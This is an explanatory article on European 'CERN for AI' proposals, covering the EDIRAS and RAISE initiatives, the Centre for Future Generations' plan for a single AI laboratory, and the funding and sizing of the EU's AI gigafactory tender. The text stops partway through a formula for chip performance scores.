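# The European Union's "CERN for AI" debate and the AI gigafactories

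## What a "CERN for AI" has meant in European politics

European politicians, researchers and think tanks use "CERN for AI" to describe proposals for a joint effort in artificial intelligence. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where states share the cost of accelerators that none of them would build alone. The proposals share the wish to repeat CERN's success but have little else in common. Some backers want a network that links existing research groups, some want a new laboratory that trains its own AI models, and some mainly want large computing centres that scientists and companies can share.

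Twelve countries founded CERN in the 1950s. According to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*, they saw that no European nation could rival the United States or the Soviet Union in nuclear physics by itself, and they drafted a binding convention to pool their resources. Five features of the result carry the analogy with AI:

1. A founding treaty obliges the members to contribute every year, in shares that follow national income. The laboratory can therefore plan machines that take decades to build.
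2. There is one common laboratory, with its own physicists, engineers and technicians. Visiting researchers from universities bring their experiments to it.
3. The members set a scientific mission. The convention confines CERN to fundamental research and rules out military work, and a council in which each state has one vote decides the programme.
4. Results and access are open. CERN has to publish its findings or make them generally available.
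5. The whole thing operates on a scale that no single member could reach.

The argument from scale is the one that carries over most easily, because of how developers make a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Such a model consists of a huge set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer runs text and other data through the model in small pieces (tokens) and nudges the parameters after each batch so that the next prediction comes out a little better. A common rule of thumb puts the work at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the largest openly available models of 2024, that gives

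6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need some 2,900 years for the job, and 16,000 chips would need a little over two months. Planners often measure capacity in "H100-equivalents", with one newer chip counting as more than one H100. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so a dozen university clusters in a dozen cities cannot substitute for one large cluster.

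In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (2024), Reddel and Pataki estimated that a European institute would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, on at most five campuses with fast links between them, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. The EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, according to the European Commission's *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025).

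The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and spending and runs programmes such as Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. Its money comes from the multiannual budget, a seven-year spending plan; the current one ends in 2027. The 27 member states and the European Parliament agree on this budget together, but the member states control most public research money themselves. EuroHPC, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, buys and runs shared supercomputers with EU and national funds. A joint undertaking is a body that the EU sets up under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run a research or technology programme.

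Outside this European debate, "CERN for AI" often refers to a worldwide project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposes that many countries and companies merge their most advanced AI work into a single civilian project, which would secure its data centres and agree on a safety plan before scaling AI far beyond human intelligence. These worldwide proposals are meant to end the race between developers, whereas the European ones are mostly meant to help Europe compete.

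### A distributed institute for AI in science

The version closest to the Commission itself began when two commissioners, Margrethe Vestager and Iliana Ivanova, asked how the EU could speed up the responsible use of AI in research. The Group of Chief Scientific Advisors responded with *Successful and timely uptake of Artificial Intelligence in science in the EU* (2024). The seven advisers delivered it on 15 April 2024, according to European Interest's *How an AI institute is designed really matters, science advisors say*. They proposed a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS), which they described as a distributed "CERN for AI in research".

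EDIRAS would offer scientists at publicly funded, non-profit institutions massive computing power, a lasting cloud infrastructure, a store of clean and responsibly collected datasets, access to people from other disciplines, and a unit for research standards and training. A separate European AI in Science Council would award flexible grants.

The advisers wanted to spread the institute out because, they noted, big science needs a single site when it depends on a single physical instrument and can otherwise work as a network. They also advised against a "single flagship objective". EDIRAS was to help researchers in any field, especially in fields where AI is still rare. The "CERN for AI" label obscures this difference from CERN, whose members pay for one machine complex serving one science.

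One of three objections to the idea came from Reddel and Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, who complained that earlier proposals for a CERN for AI "focused narrowly on AI usage in science and academia". The description is fair, but the advisers had been asked only about science, and they did recommend public money for large models built for scientific work.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, which concerns EDIRAS's successor, gives the fullest version of the complaint that a distributed institute is too scattered. It argues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind advanced by putting dense groups of researchers next to very large computers, and that Europe's fragmentation drives its researchers towards such places abroad. How much this counts against EDIRAS depends on the work, since a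 climate scientist can apply a model from Warsaw over a network, but a team training a frontier model probably cannot work that way.

The remaining objection, about money, is harder to answer. The advisers called for "ongoing funding" but gave no figure for EDIRAS in the recommendation that proposes it.

Three months later, on 18 July 2024, Ursula von der Leyen published *Political Guidelines*, her programme for a second term as Commission president. One sentence in it promised a European AI Research Council in which Europeans would pool their resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". This combined two different models. A research council in EU usage, such as the existing European Research Council, gives grants to scientists who stay at their own universities, while CERN runs a laboratory. In September 2024 The Next Web's *CERN for AI may be the EU’s ‘last chance’* (2024) still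 described details as "scarce".

The proposed European AI research council became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The title of the Commission's 2025 consultation on its plans still included the phrase "paving the way for a European AI research council", but the subtitle of the strategy adopted on 8 October 2025 referred to RAISE instead. The same day, EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025), a notice on the EU's portal for researchers, described RAISE as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'".

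RAISE is meant to be virtual. Maria Cristina Russo, a Commission director, told the launch conference that there would be no new physical institute and that the task was "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. RAISE has two aims, to advance research that improves AI itself and to expand the use of AI across the sciences. Its core is to consist of Thematic Networks of Excellence, each linking leading groups in one discipline, and a European Network of Frontier AI Labs. The Commission plans to build it in phases, starting with a small secretariat and moving to a larger structure under the next multiannual budget.

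That conference took place in Copenhagen, where two commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Ekaterina Zaharieva, launched the pilot on 3 November 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025). The strategy gives the pilot €108 million from Horizon Europe's programme for 2026 and 2027. Science|Business' *EU’s AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025) put the sum at €107 million and listed four planned items: €30 million for scientific foundation models, €28 million for networks of excellence, €30 million for a doctoral network and €32 million for laboratory automation. These add up to €120 million, so some of the figures were presumably provisional; the Commission had yet to publish the full programme. By any of these figures, the pilot's budget is little more than 0.1 per cent of Horizon Europe's €93.5 billion. The Commission also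 planned to move €600 million from the same fund to the AI gigafactories, the large computing centres that belong to a different version of the "CERN for AI" idea.

RAISE had a mixed reception in Copenhagen. Nathan Benaich, a venture capitalist and co-author of an annual report on the AI industry, told Science|Business that EU investments in AI were "perpetually 10-100 times too small" and that after three sessions on RAISE he still had no idea what it was in concrete terms. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association called it "a process rather than a structure". The heads of two groups of research universities supported the plan and asked for much more money.

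Others worried that Horizon funding was too slow and inflexible. Projects under the 2026–27 programme might not start until 2028 or 2029. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, pointed out that Horizon projects then running dated from before ChatGPT and had little freedom to change course. Such delays do more damage in AI than in particle physics, and a bigger budget would not fix them. Zaharieva said she wanted to let scientists change direction mid-project.

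A year on, RAISE is mostly a means of coordination. At the end of August 2026 it was still in its pilot phase, and applications for its academic advisory board were open until 4 September, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Call for experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board is closing soon* (2026). One of the pilot calls, the European Commission's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, is for a network of materials science laboratories.

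At a summit in Dublin on 15 October 2026, the Commission presented three online platforms, for information, discussion and monitoring, and invited companies and foundations to pledge resources. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) names Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral, Sanofi and the Novo Nordisk Foundation among the first to do so. They can contribute computing capacity, access to models, software licences or training. These contributions are voluntary and reviewed yearly, whereas CERN's members owe theirs under a treaty. Some come from the American firms whose lead the strategy is supposed to reduce. Also in Dublin, CERN and the French company Mistral announced that they would develop what the Commission describes as the largest foundation model in physics.

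### A central laboratory

The call for a central laboratory is older than EDIRAS. On 18 June 2018 some 600 AI researchers launched CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, since renamed CAIRNE. In its fifth-anniversary statement, CLAIRE (2023) reports that more than 2,100 experts signed up within ninety days and that nine EU governments later expressed support. The network's web page *CERN for AI* describes the idea as one of the "signature elements" of its programme since 2018.

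CLAIRE always intended its central laboratory to be part of a wider network. In *A European Vision for AI*, it proposes a new "Google-scale" facility together with centres of excellence across the continent. CLAIRE argues in its *FAQ* that a single hub can provide state-of-the-art infrastructure and bring people together to exchange ideas and expertise. Fears of brain drain and dependence on foreign technology motivated the proposal.

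One worry is that a hub would draw the best people away from the regional centres. In a summary of its proposal, CLAIRE suggested giving outstanding scientists and students second appointments, so that they would spend only part of their time at the hub or at another centre in the network. University physicists who run experiments at CERN work in much the same way.

In the summary, CLAIRE also expected total funding of about ten times that of a "FET Flagship" over at least ten years, which it compared with CERN's funding. The FET Flagships were EU research programmes planned at roughly €1 billion each over a decade. The proposal therefore implies something like €10 billion, and the RAISE pilot's budget is about one per cent of that.

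The need to house AI research in one building is less obvious than CLAIRE's comparison suggests. A particle detector has to be where the beam is, and people have to go there at least to build it, whereas anyone with an account can use a computing cluster remotely. The advisers' test, whether a project depends on a single physical instrument, therefore only partly settles the question for AI, because the chips need to be close together but the scientists can work elsewhere. The case for a common laboratory has to rest on how the staff work. Training a large model is a long engineering project in which a few hundred specialists depend on one another daily, and a permanent staff keeps what it learns from one model to the next. That seems a good argument if the goal is a frontier model, but it is a weak one if the goal is to help historians and chemists use AI. A good part of the quarrel between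 supporters of the two versions comes from that difference in goals.

By 2023 CLAIRE was asking for investment in "publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure", along with research and pre-competitive development, the stage before companies turn results into competing products. The Centre for Future Generations has since produced the most detailed plan for a central laboratory, which would both build and study general-purpose models.

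### Shared computing infrastructure

The third version includes the computing infrastructure but not the laboratory. In the July 2024 guidelines, von der Leyen promised "AI factories", which would open new supercomputing capacity to start-ups and industry within 100 days. These are computing and support centres attached to EuroHPC's public supercomputers. The comparison with CERN then applied to the research council, which the guidelines list separately. Von der Leyen first applied it to computing in February 2025, in a speech that presented the much larger AI gigafactories and InvestAI, the scheme meant to help pay for them.

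A shared pool of AI chips would resemble CERN's accelerator, which is the expensive part of the laboratory and is used by groups from many countries to study their own questions. Few universities or young companies could pay for thousands of AI chips, and a pool would let them try things that are now out of reach. But anyone with money can already rent AI chips from a commercial cloud, while the Large Hadron Collider has no commercial equivalent. A public computing centre must therefore justify itself by its price, its terms of access or its independence from foreign suppliers. A computing centre also has no research programme, so the rules for allocating computing time shape the research it produces, as the council of member states does at CERN.

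The other two versions both need such centres. Computing power was first on the list of services EDIRAS was to provide, and a central laboratory could not train anything without it. The Centre for Future Generations therefore proposed that RAISE become the main user of the public share of gigafactory time, and that its teams start in the smaller AI factories and on rented cloud capacity rather than wait for the gigafactories to be built. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 13 November, in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, that the gigafactory plan was stalling when EU leaders met in Dublin that month for their first summit on AI.

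## The Centre for Future Generations' plan for a single European AI laboratory

The Centre for Future Generations set out its plan for a central laboratory in two reports. *CERN for AI: The EU's seat at the table* (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, September 2024) made the case for the laboratory and estimated its cost. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) followed a few months later with a blueprint for its research structure, governing bodies and legal form.

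### The argument and its price

The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe lags far behind in frontier AI, that catching up costs more than any one European state or company can pay, and that depending on foreign models is risky. It therefore proposes that Europe pool its money, chips and researchers in one institution.

To show that Europe lagged in AI, Juijn and colleagues counted some 32,000 AI chips, most of them older types, in EuroHPC's eight supercomputers, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. The best European model, from the French company Mistral, ranked eleventh on a public leaderboard. More than 13% of the AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe had left for the United States.

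A laboratory may be the wrong remedy for Europe's largely undisputed lag. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves blame much of the lag on cautious investors and a market split by language and regulation, and a laboratory would change neither. They reply that Europe needs both market reform and public projects, as Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, argued in a 2024 report on EU competitiveness. That is reasonable, but it means the laboratory's economic benefits depend on reforms outside its control. Without those reforms, others could again profit from Europe's research, as Petropoulos and colleagues think happened with the internet.

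The Centre for Future Generations estimates that the second step would cost €31.5 billion over three years, which it rounds to a range of €30–35 billion. Most of the money would pay for Nvidia's superchips, each containing two AI chips, and the networks and buildings they need.

| Item | Three-year cost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | €13 billion | 200,000 at €65,000 each |
| Interconnect | €5 billion | 28% on top of the chip price within racks, 15% between them |
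| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, 80% utilisation, 25% overhead |
| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and governance |

Two of these lines do not follow from their assumptions. The energy figures give

470,000 kW × 0.8 × 1.25 × 26,280 hours × €0.07 ≈ €0.9 billion,

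and the two interconnect markups add up to €5.6 billion. The differences nearly cancel, so the total hardly moves.

Reddel and Pataki (2024) claimed in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment* that the best AI chips are too expensive for any single European company or country. This is an overstatement for the larger countries, since the plan would cost about €10.5 billion a year and Germany's defence budget is several times that. More accurately, no government is likely to take such a risk alone when its neighbours would share the benefits.

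Juijn and colleagues thought it unrealistic to fund the laboratory from the existing EU budget. They considered joint borrowing, which the EU used during the pandemic, and a pool of EU, national and private funds. The blueprint relies mainly on such a pool, plus income from licensing models and renting out spare chips. Since AI chips last about four years on average, the laboratory would need another large sum soon after spending the first.

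The Centre for Future Generations intended the laboratory to be level with the leading companies in 2026, but the proposed budget of €31.5 billion over three years would no longer be enough. In January 2025 Microsoft's chief executive was already planning to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, more than twice the laboratory's three-year budget. According to the Centre's *Frontier AI initiative*, a later statement of its position, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold every year. At that rate a two-year delay multiplies the cost by about twelve. €31.5 billion would still pay for some very large training runs, but it would not match companies that spend more than that every year.

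Petropoulos and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the leaders with comparatively modest resources. They argued that progress now depended more on reinforcement learning after the main training run and on letting models compute for longer before they answer, so the richest developer would not automatically win. This supports a European attempt to compete, but it weakens the argument for pooling resources, because perhaps a single European company could also get near the frontier with modest funding.

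The fear about dependence is that foreign suppliers could raise prices, withhold products or build models that Europeans cannot trust in their power grids. The laboratory would only partly reduce that risk, because it would still buy its chips from an American company. Openly released models might reduce it more cheaply. Juijn and colleagues concede that if such models keep up with the best closed ones, building everything from scratch makes less sense, and the laboratory should mostly improve what others release. However, they caution that a licence can change. Meta had already restricted the licence for its Llama 3.1 model in the EU.

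### Research on trustworthy AI

The Centre wants the laboratory to try neglected approaches rather than copy the American companies, which have more experience and will continue to have better infrastructure. The laboratory's main goal would be "trustworthy AI", a term from the EU's ethics guidelines. As the 2024 report paraphrases them, the guidelines call for systems that are safe, robust and secure, that a wide range of people help shape, and for which someone is accountable. Reddel and Pataki set a higher standard when they wrote that "provably lawful, ethical and robust" models do not yet exist. Researchers can sometimes prove that a system's outputs stay within stated limits. To prove that it is ethical, they would first have to write down what ethics requires, and the plan has no method for that.

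The research programme is more concrete than the definition. The 2024 report suggests between three and ten lines of work in parallel and gives four examples:

- Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit logical reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry 2, which solves olympiad geometry problems, is one.
- Safety by design aims at mathematical guarantees that a system cannot leave specified bounds. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, has put £59 million into this.
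- "Bounded" systems would imitate human reasoning so that their behaviour is easier to predict.
- Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a trained model for the patterns that produce its answers, and tries to alter them.

Petropoulos and colleagues divide the laboratory's work into foundational research, scaling, applications and hardware. Scaling would include general-purpose models for sectors that need reliability, and applications might range from cybersecurity to managing power grids. At least a quarter of computing and staff spending would have to go to foundational research, since projects with faster results might otherwise crowd it out. That is a modest minimum for an institution meant to solve an open scientific problem, although some of the scaling work would also test safety methods.

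The research structure borrows from ARPA, the American defence research agency that funded the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would first spend three months developing a plan and defending it before independent experts. They would then get a budget, a deadline of five to seven years and wide freedom to hire, buy and give grants. The Centre expects most programmes to fail and would be satisfied if about one in ten reached its goal.

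Much of this work would take place at universities and companies around Europe. Teams inside the laboratory would handle research that is sensitive or needs years of close collaboration, such as training large models. The blueprint also calls for a large group of "systems engineers", who would look for practical problems that the research could solve and connect teams that need each other's results. For instance, if one team has an algorithm for a new kind of chip, a systems engineer might persuade the hardware team to build the chip.

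The laboratory would decide how widely to share each model based on how dangerous it was. By default it would release its models openly, so that small companies could build on them. If misuse of a model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone design a biological weapon, the laboratory would license it only to vetted companies, which would pay towards its research. The most dangerous models would stay on the laboratory's computers. Customers would send requests and receive answers, and the laboratory would need a product team to serve them. This approach is sensible, but it requires the laboratory to recognise dangerous capabilities before release, because nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded.

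Security would follow the same logic. Juijn and colleagues use a scale from the American research organisation RAND that matches five levels of protection to five classes of attacker. Open research would have level 1 or 2 and sensitive research level 3 or 4. They expect a laboratory of this size to face attackers of the third and fourth classes, with roughly $1 million and $10 million to spend on an operation. But their immediate priority for the models themselves is level 3, which is designed to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Stopping the routine operations of a capable state requires level 4, which they would at first apply only to vetting staff. Level 3 seems too low a starting point for the models of a laboratory meant to protect Europe from hostile states.

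### Who would decide

Member countries would have the final say through a Member Representative Board, with one political representative from each country and possibly one from the Commission to break ties. Votes would partly reflect how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Companies could advise but not vote. The board would appoint and dismiss the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve major decisions to scale up or release a model. The executive director would choose the other directors and run the laboratory from day to day.

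Two boards of independent experts would advise the politicians:

- The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish part of its findings. It would also draft a plan for tightening the laboratory's own governance as AI became more capable, with the triggers agreed in advance.
- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on enlarging programmes and releasing models. With the directors it would write the safety and security rules, and it would then audit how well the laboratory followed them.

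Petropoulos and colleagues chose politicians over scientists for the main board because they expect governments to seek influence anyway and would rather have it in the open. This means ministers could overrule both expert boards on a dangerous release. No outside body would formally supervise the main board, so the chief protection would be the published audits, which would work only if someone in its own country punished a government for ignoring them.

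The founding members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, together with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security research. Admitting new countries might require both a supermajority of all members and a supermajority of the founders, and the rules would allow members to be suspended or expelled.

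The centre asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit organisation, to compare six existing models for the laboratory's legal form. It favoured a joint undertaking, like EuroHPC. A joint undertaking can combine public and private money, admit countries outside the EU, sell what it develops and set its own terms of employment. It is also quicker to set up than a treaty organisation like CERN. EuroHPC started work ten months after the Commission proposed it.

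### Whether a public body could hire and move fast enough

EuroHPC is also the best evidence against the plan. The EU's auditors found in their report on 2023 that it had managed to recruit only 21 more people, for a total of 36. The proposed laboratory would have 3,000 staff. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that EuroHPC accepted the EU's restrictive staff rules voluntarily and that a new joint undertaking could refuse them. They also cite the UK's AI Safety Institute, which overcame bureaucratic obstacles and quickly hired well-known researchers.

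This shows that a government can build a good technical team, but the British institute was set up to test models, and a laboratory that trains them needs far more people. The budget of €500,000 per employee would be generous for most European engineers, but it would not match the millions of dollars in shares that the centre itself says leading companies have offered top researchers. The laboratory would have to attract them with scientific freedom and large computers, and the growing cost of staying at the frontier makes those computers harder to provide.

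Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of AI, attacked the plan on different grounds. According to Konrad Seifert's blog post replying to him, Walsh objected to the academic credentials behind it. Seifert pointed to the history of CERN. The Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie lent his name to the 1949 proposal but did little else, while the less famous Edoardo Amaldi worked out what an accelerator would need and spent years persuading governments. In Seifert's view, great institutions depend on hard work, the right contacts and integrity, and little on journal publications.

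Seifert jokingly calls the post close to propaganda, and Amaldi's example only partly supports its conclusion. Amaldi was an accomplished physicist who had worked in Enrico Fermi's group in Rome and turned down a professorship in Chicago. According to the blueprint, only internationally recognised figures could launch the laboratory. Credentials therefore matter a good deal in choosing who leads it, but they are a poor reason to reject a plan whose costs and voting rules anyone can check.

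CERN's history also suggests that the AI laboratory could take years to set up. CERN's founders needed almost four and a half years to get from de Broglie's proposal to full ratification. A joint undertaking would avoid the need for a new treaty, but the countries would still have to agree on funding, voting weights and a host city.

### Racing, and the choice between one site and a network

Another frontier developer could add to the race that the Centre blames for careless releases. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that projects of this kind will begin with talk of sovereignty or trustworthy AI and end as one more laboratory building models, two or three generations behind unless everyone pauses. It proposes instead an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

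The centre answers that a public-private non-profit can put research first because it escapes the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". It would escape some of the commercial pressure, but the governments funding it would want economic growth and independence from the United States and China, and those aims would also push it to release. Non-profit status is also a weak safeguard. Juijn and colleagues complain that "toothless" non-profit boards had failed to restrain the heads of AI companies. A European laboratory would probably not make the leading developers hurry if it stayed well behind them. If it caught up, there would be a real risk of that, and the expert boards meant to contain the risk could only advise.

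The plan has never put everything in one place. The researchers would work in one city, and up to five computing campuses could be built wherever there is land and clean power. Each campus would have 40,000 superchips, enough to train models of the size that the leading companies were developing in 2024. The Centre admits that a network would bring more diverse opinions, wider access and more experimentation. It preferred a hub because skilled people are scarce, and gave Silicon Valley as its main example.

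The blueprint moved partway towards a network by giving open research to partner institutions across Europe, which also gives more countries a reason to pay. CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University and Morten Irgens still argued in February 2026 for a single centre with long-term public funding. They warned against diluting or repackaging the idea of a CERN for AI, and they consider distributed computing investments insufficient. The Centre for Future Generations' mixed arrangement seems better suited to a laboratory that would do both frontier training and foundational research.

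### How the plan has changed

The blueprint kept the 2024 budget, but the Centre for Future Generations has since supported a narrower laboratory. It endorsed the non-profit Frontier AI Initiative announced by France, Germany and the Commission, which was due to start in the first quarter of 2026. In this version, the AI gigafactories would supply the computing power, RAISE would coordinate Europe's existing researchers, and the laboratory would keep the security-sensitive work that is best done in-house. Using the gigafactories would cut up to €24.5 billion for chips, networks and buildings from the laboratory's budget, but the laboratory would then depend on computing centres that others have yet to build.

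The centre has also broadened its advice. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), published with RAND Europe, calls for a European preparedness plan. Three people who co-wrote the blueprint contributed to it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The centre's *AI preparedness* recommends AI-assisted cyber defence, high-security data centres under European control and research to make open models safer to release.

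On 2 December 2026 the French presidency announced a laboratory with a similar public-private structure, in Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that seven countries back the laboratory, which will be a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, plus public computing time. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives its full name as the European Future AI Lab and reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

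That is roughly a thirtieth of what the centre asked for in 2024. The private money comes to €160 million a year, enough to employ about 320 people at the plan's own staff costs. The laboratory's chances of training a frontier model will therefore depend largely on how much public computing time it gets.

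## How the AI gigafactories are to be funded, chosen and built

The AI gigafactory scheme is the largest planned source of public computing time in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen announced it in Paris in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. In EU finance, "mobilise" covers both public money that officials intend to spend and private money they hope to attract. Companies and investors had promised €150 billion of the total, and the €20 billion target also included private investment.

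Von der Leyen spoke of four gigafactories. In April 2025 the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan raised the number to as many as five, and the Commission asked companies whether they would like to build one. It received 76 non-binding expressions of interest.

In January 2026, the member states adopted Regulation 2026/150, which made the gigafactories part of EuroHPC's mission and limited how much the EU may pay. EuroHPC JU had told national governments that it planned to open the tender in February 2026 or later. The tender opened on 30 July, for up to seven sites. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* links the higher number of sites to strong interest the year before.

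### What is committed, planned and hoped for

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into two lots. Each consortium builds in two phases and must commit to a minimum size for each phase.

| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
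| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The minimum sizes for phase 2 include the chips from phase 1, while the sums of money are separate. The EU's total is therefore

phase 1: 4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion,

phase 2: 4 × €400 million + 3 × €800 million = €4 billion.

Member states must at least match each EU payment, which brings public funding to €10 billion. The Commission hopes private investors will add more than €20 billion, giving the headline figure of €30 billion.

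Only the first €1 billion is committed, as Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* on the day the tender opened. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 multiannual budget, which is still under negotiation, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC. The states' contributions are likewise firm for phase 1 and indicative for phase 2. Even with every state's phase 1 pledge in place, firm public money would total €2 billion, or about 7% of the €30 billion.

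InvestAI has a small role in the tender. Bidders' plans for closing a funding gap may include support they expect from it or from the European Investment Bank, and evaluators judge how credible those plans are.

### Buying computing time

EuroHPC estimates that each gigafactory will require an investment of at least €4–5 billion. The consortium pays for the land, the building, the chips, the electricity and the staff. The EU and the states sign a contract to buy computing time and pay for it in instalments over five years, starting when the site opens. This makes them anchor customers, meaning large buyers who commit in advance. Their commitment makes a computing centre easier to finance, because a bank will lend more readily to a company that already has a contract with 18 governments.

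Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation also allowed the EU and the states to contribute directly to the investment. EuroHPC first intended to let each consortium choose between an upfront contribution and a purchase, but the July tender offers only the purchase. This protects taxpayers, who pay nothing for a site that never opens, but the consortium has to raise the whole cost first, and the payments are worth less to it because they come later. If the EU paid €200 million in five equal instalments at the end of each year, and the consortium borrowed at 8%, the payments would be worth about €160 million on opening day. Under the earlier plan, EuroHPC would have adjusted the instalments for the cost of capital, whereas the tender limits the purchase itself.

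That limit is 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and the necessary software all count towards this cost. The building, general utilities and running costs do not. In each phase the EU pays the fixed amount or 17%, whichever is lower. For a Lot 2 site in phase 1, the two are equal when

0.17 × equipment cost = €200 million, so equipment cost ≈ €1.18 billion.

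The EU contributes 17% of what a consortium spends on equipment, up to a maximum of €200 million, which is reached at about €1.18 billion of spending. A consortium that spends €800 million gets €136 million, and one that spends €2 billion gets €200 million.

A consortium that builds only the minimum would probably spend well under €1.18 billion. At the prices that the Centre for Future Generations assumed for its laboratory's chips and networks, 40,000 H100-equivalents would cost about €540 million, of which the EU would pay €92 million. Storage, cooling and software would add to the bill, and prices have changed since 2024, but the total would have to double before the EU paid the full amount. In phase 2, a Lot 2 site would need another €4.7 billion of equipment, about EuroHPC's estimate for an entire gigafactory, to collect its €800 million. The EU might therefore spend less than the €4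 billion planned for phase 2, even if the money becomes available.

The public buyers get more than bare chips. EuroHPC distinguishes three layers of service:

- Layer 1 is managed access to the machines, for expert teams that bring their own software.
- Layer 2 adds ready-made tools for building, training and adapting models, mainly for scientists and developers.
- Layer 3 offers finished models and services such as translation, for public administrations and small companies with no AI specialists.

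Half of the time bought from Lot 1 sites in phase 1 will be for layer 3. In Lot 2 the share is 40%, and the rest goes to the first two layers.

The amount of computing time the money buys will depend on the bids. Suppose a Lot 2 consortium charges €1 per H100-equivalent per hour and receives the full €400 million from the EU and the states for phase 1. That pays for 400 million hours, or about 9,100 H100-equivalents running day and night for five years, which is a little under a quarter of the minimum size of a site. At €2 per hour, the money would buy half as much.

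A team using 9,100 H100s at once could train a model the size of the largest open models of 2024 in about four months. The tender does not guarantee public users simultaneous access to that many chips. When a public user needs a single large block, the consortium only has to provide it "on a best-efforts basis", alongside its commercial customers' work.

### How large the sites have to be

The regulation defines a gigafactory as having at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI factory. EuroHPC uses JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany, as the benchmark and puts its capacity at about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The phase 2 minimums meet the definition, at 3.1 and 4.2 times JUPITER. The phase 1 minimums fall short of it, since a Lot 1 site could open at about the size of JUPITER and a Lot 2 site at 1.7 times its size. If the next multiannual budget contained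 no money for phase 2, Europe might end up with several gigafactories that are only roughly as powerful as JUPITER.

Some press reports have treated 75,000 or 100,000 as the number of physical chips, or as the size at which a site opens. Both readings are wrong, although the tender invites the first by using the words "75,000 AI chips" in one of its own examples. The figures are in H100-equivalents, and bidders are supposed to install much newer chips than the H100, which dates from 2022. EuroHPC's conversion table of July 2026 counts each chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks as 4.55 H100s and each chip in the newer Vera Rubin racks as 7.26. Dividing the minimums by these scores gives the number of chips a consortium would really have to install:

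| Minimum | H100-equivalents | GB300 chips | Vera Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, phase 1 | 25,000 | 5,500 | 3,400 |
| Lot 1, phase 2 | 75,000 | 16,500 | 10,300 |
| Lot 2, phase 1 | 40,000 | 8,800 | 5,500 |
| Lot 2, phase 2 | 100,000 | 22,000 | 13,800 |

A Vera Rubin rack holds 72 chips, so 48 racks would be enough to open a Lot 1 gigafactory. The seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of phase 2. The 200,000 superchips in the Centre for Future Generations' laboratory would have been equivalent to nearly 1.4 million H100s by the same table.

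The scores come from a formula that combines two limits on a chip's speed, how fast it calculates and how fast its memory delivers data. For each level of numerical precision,

P = 1 / (1/M + 1/C),

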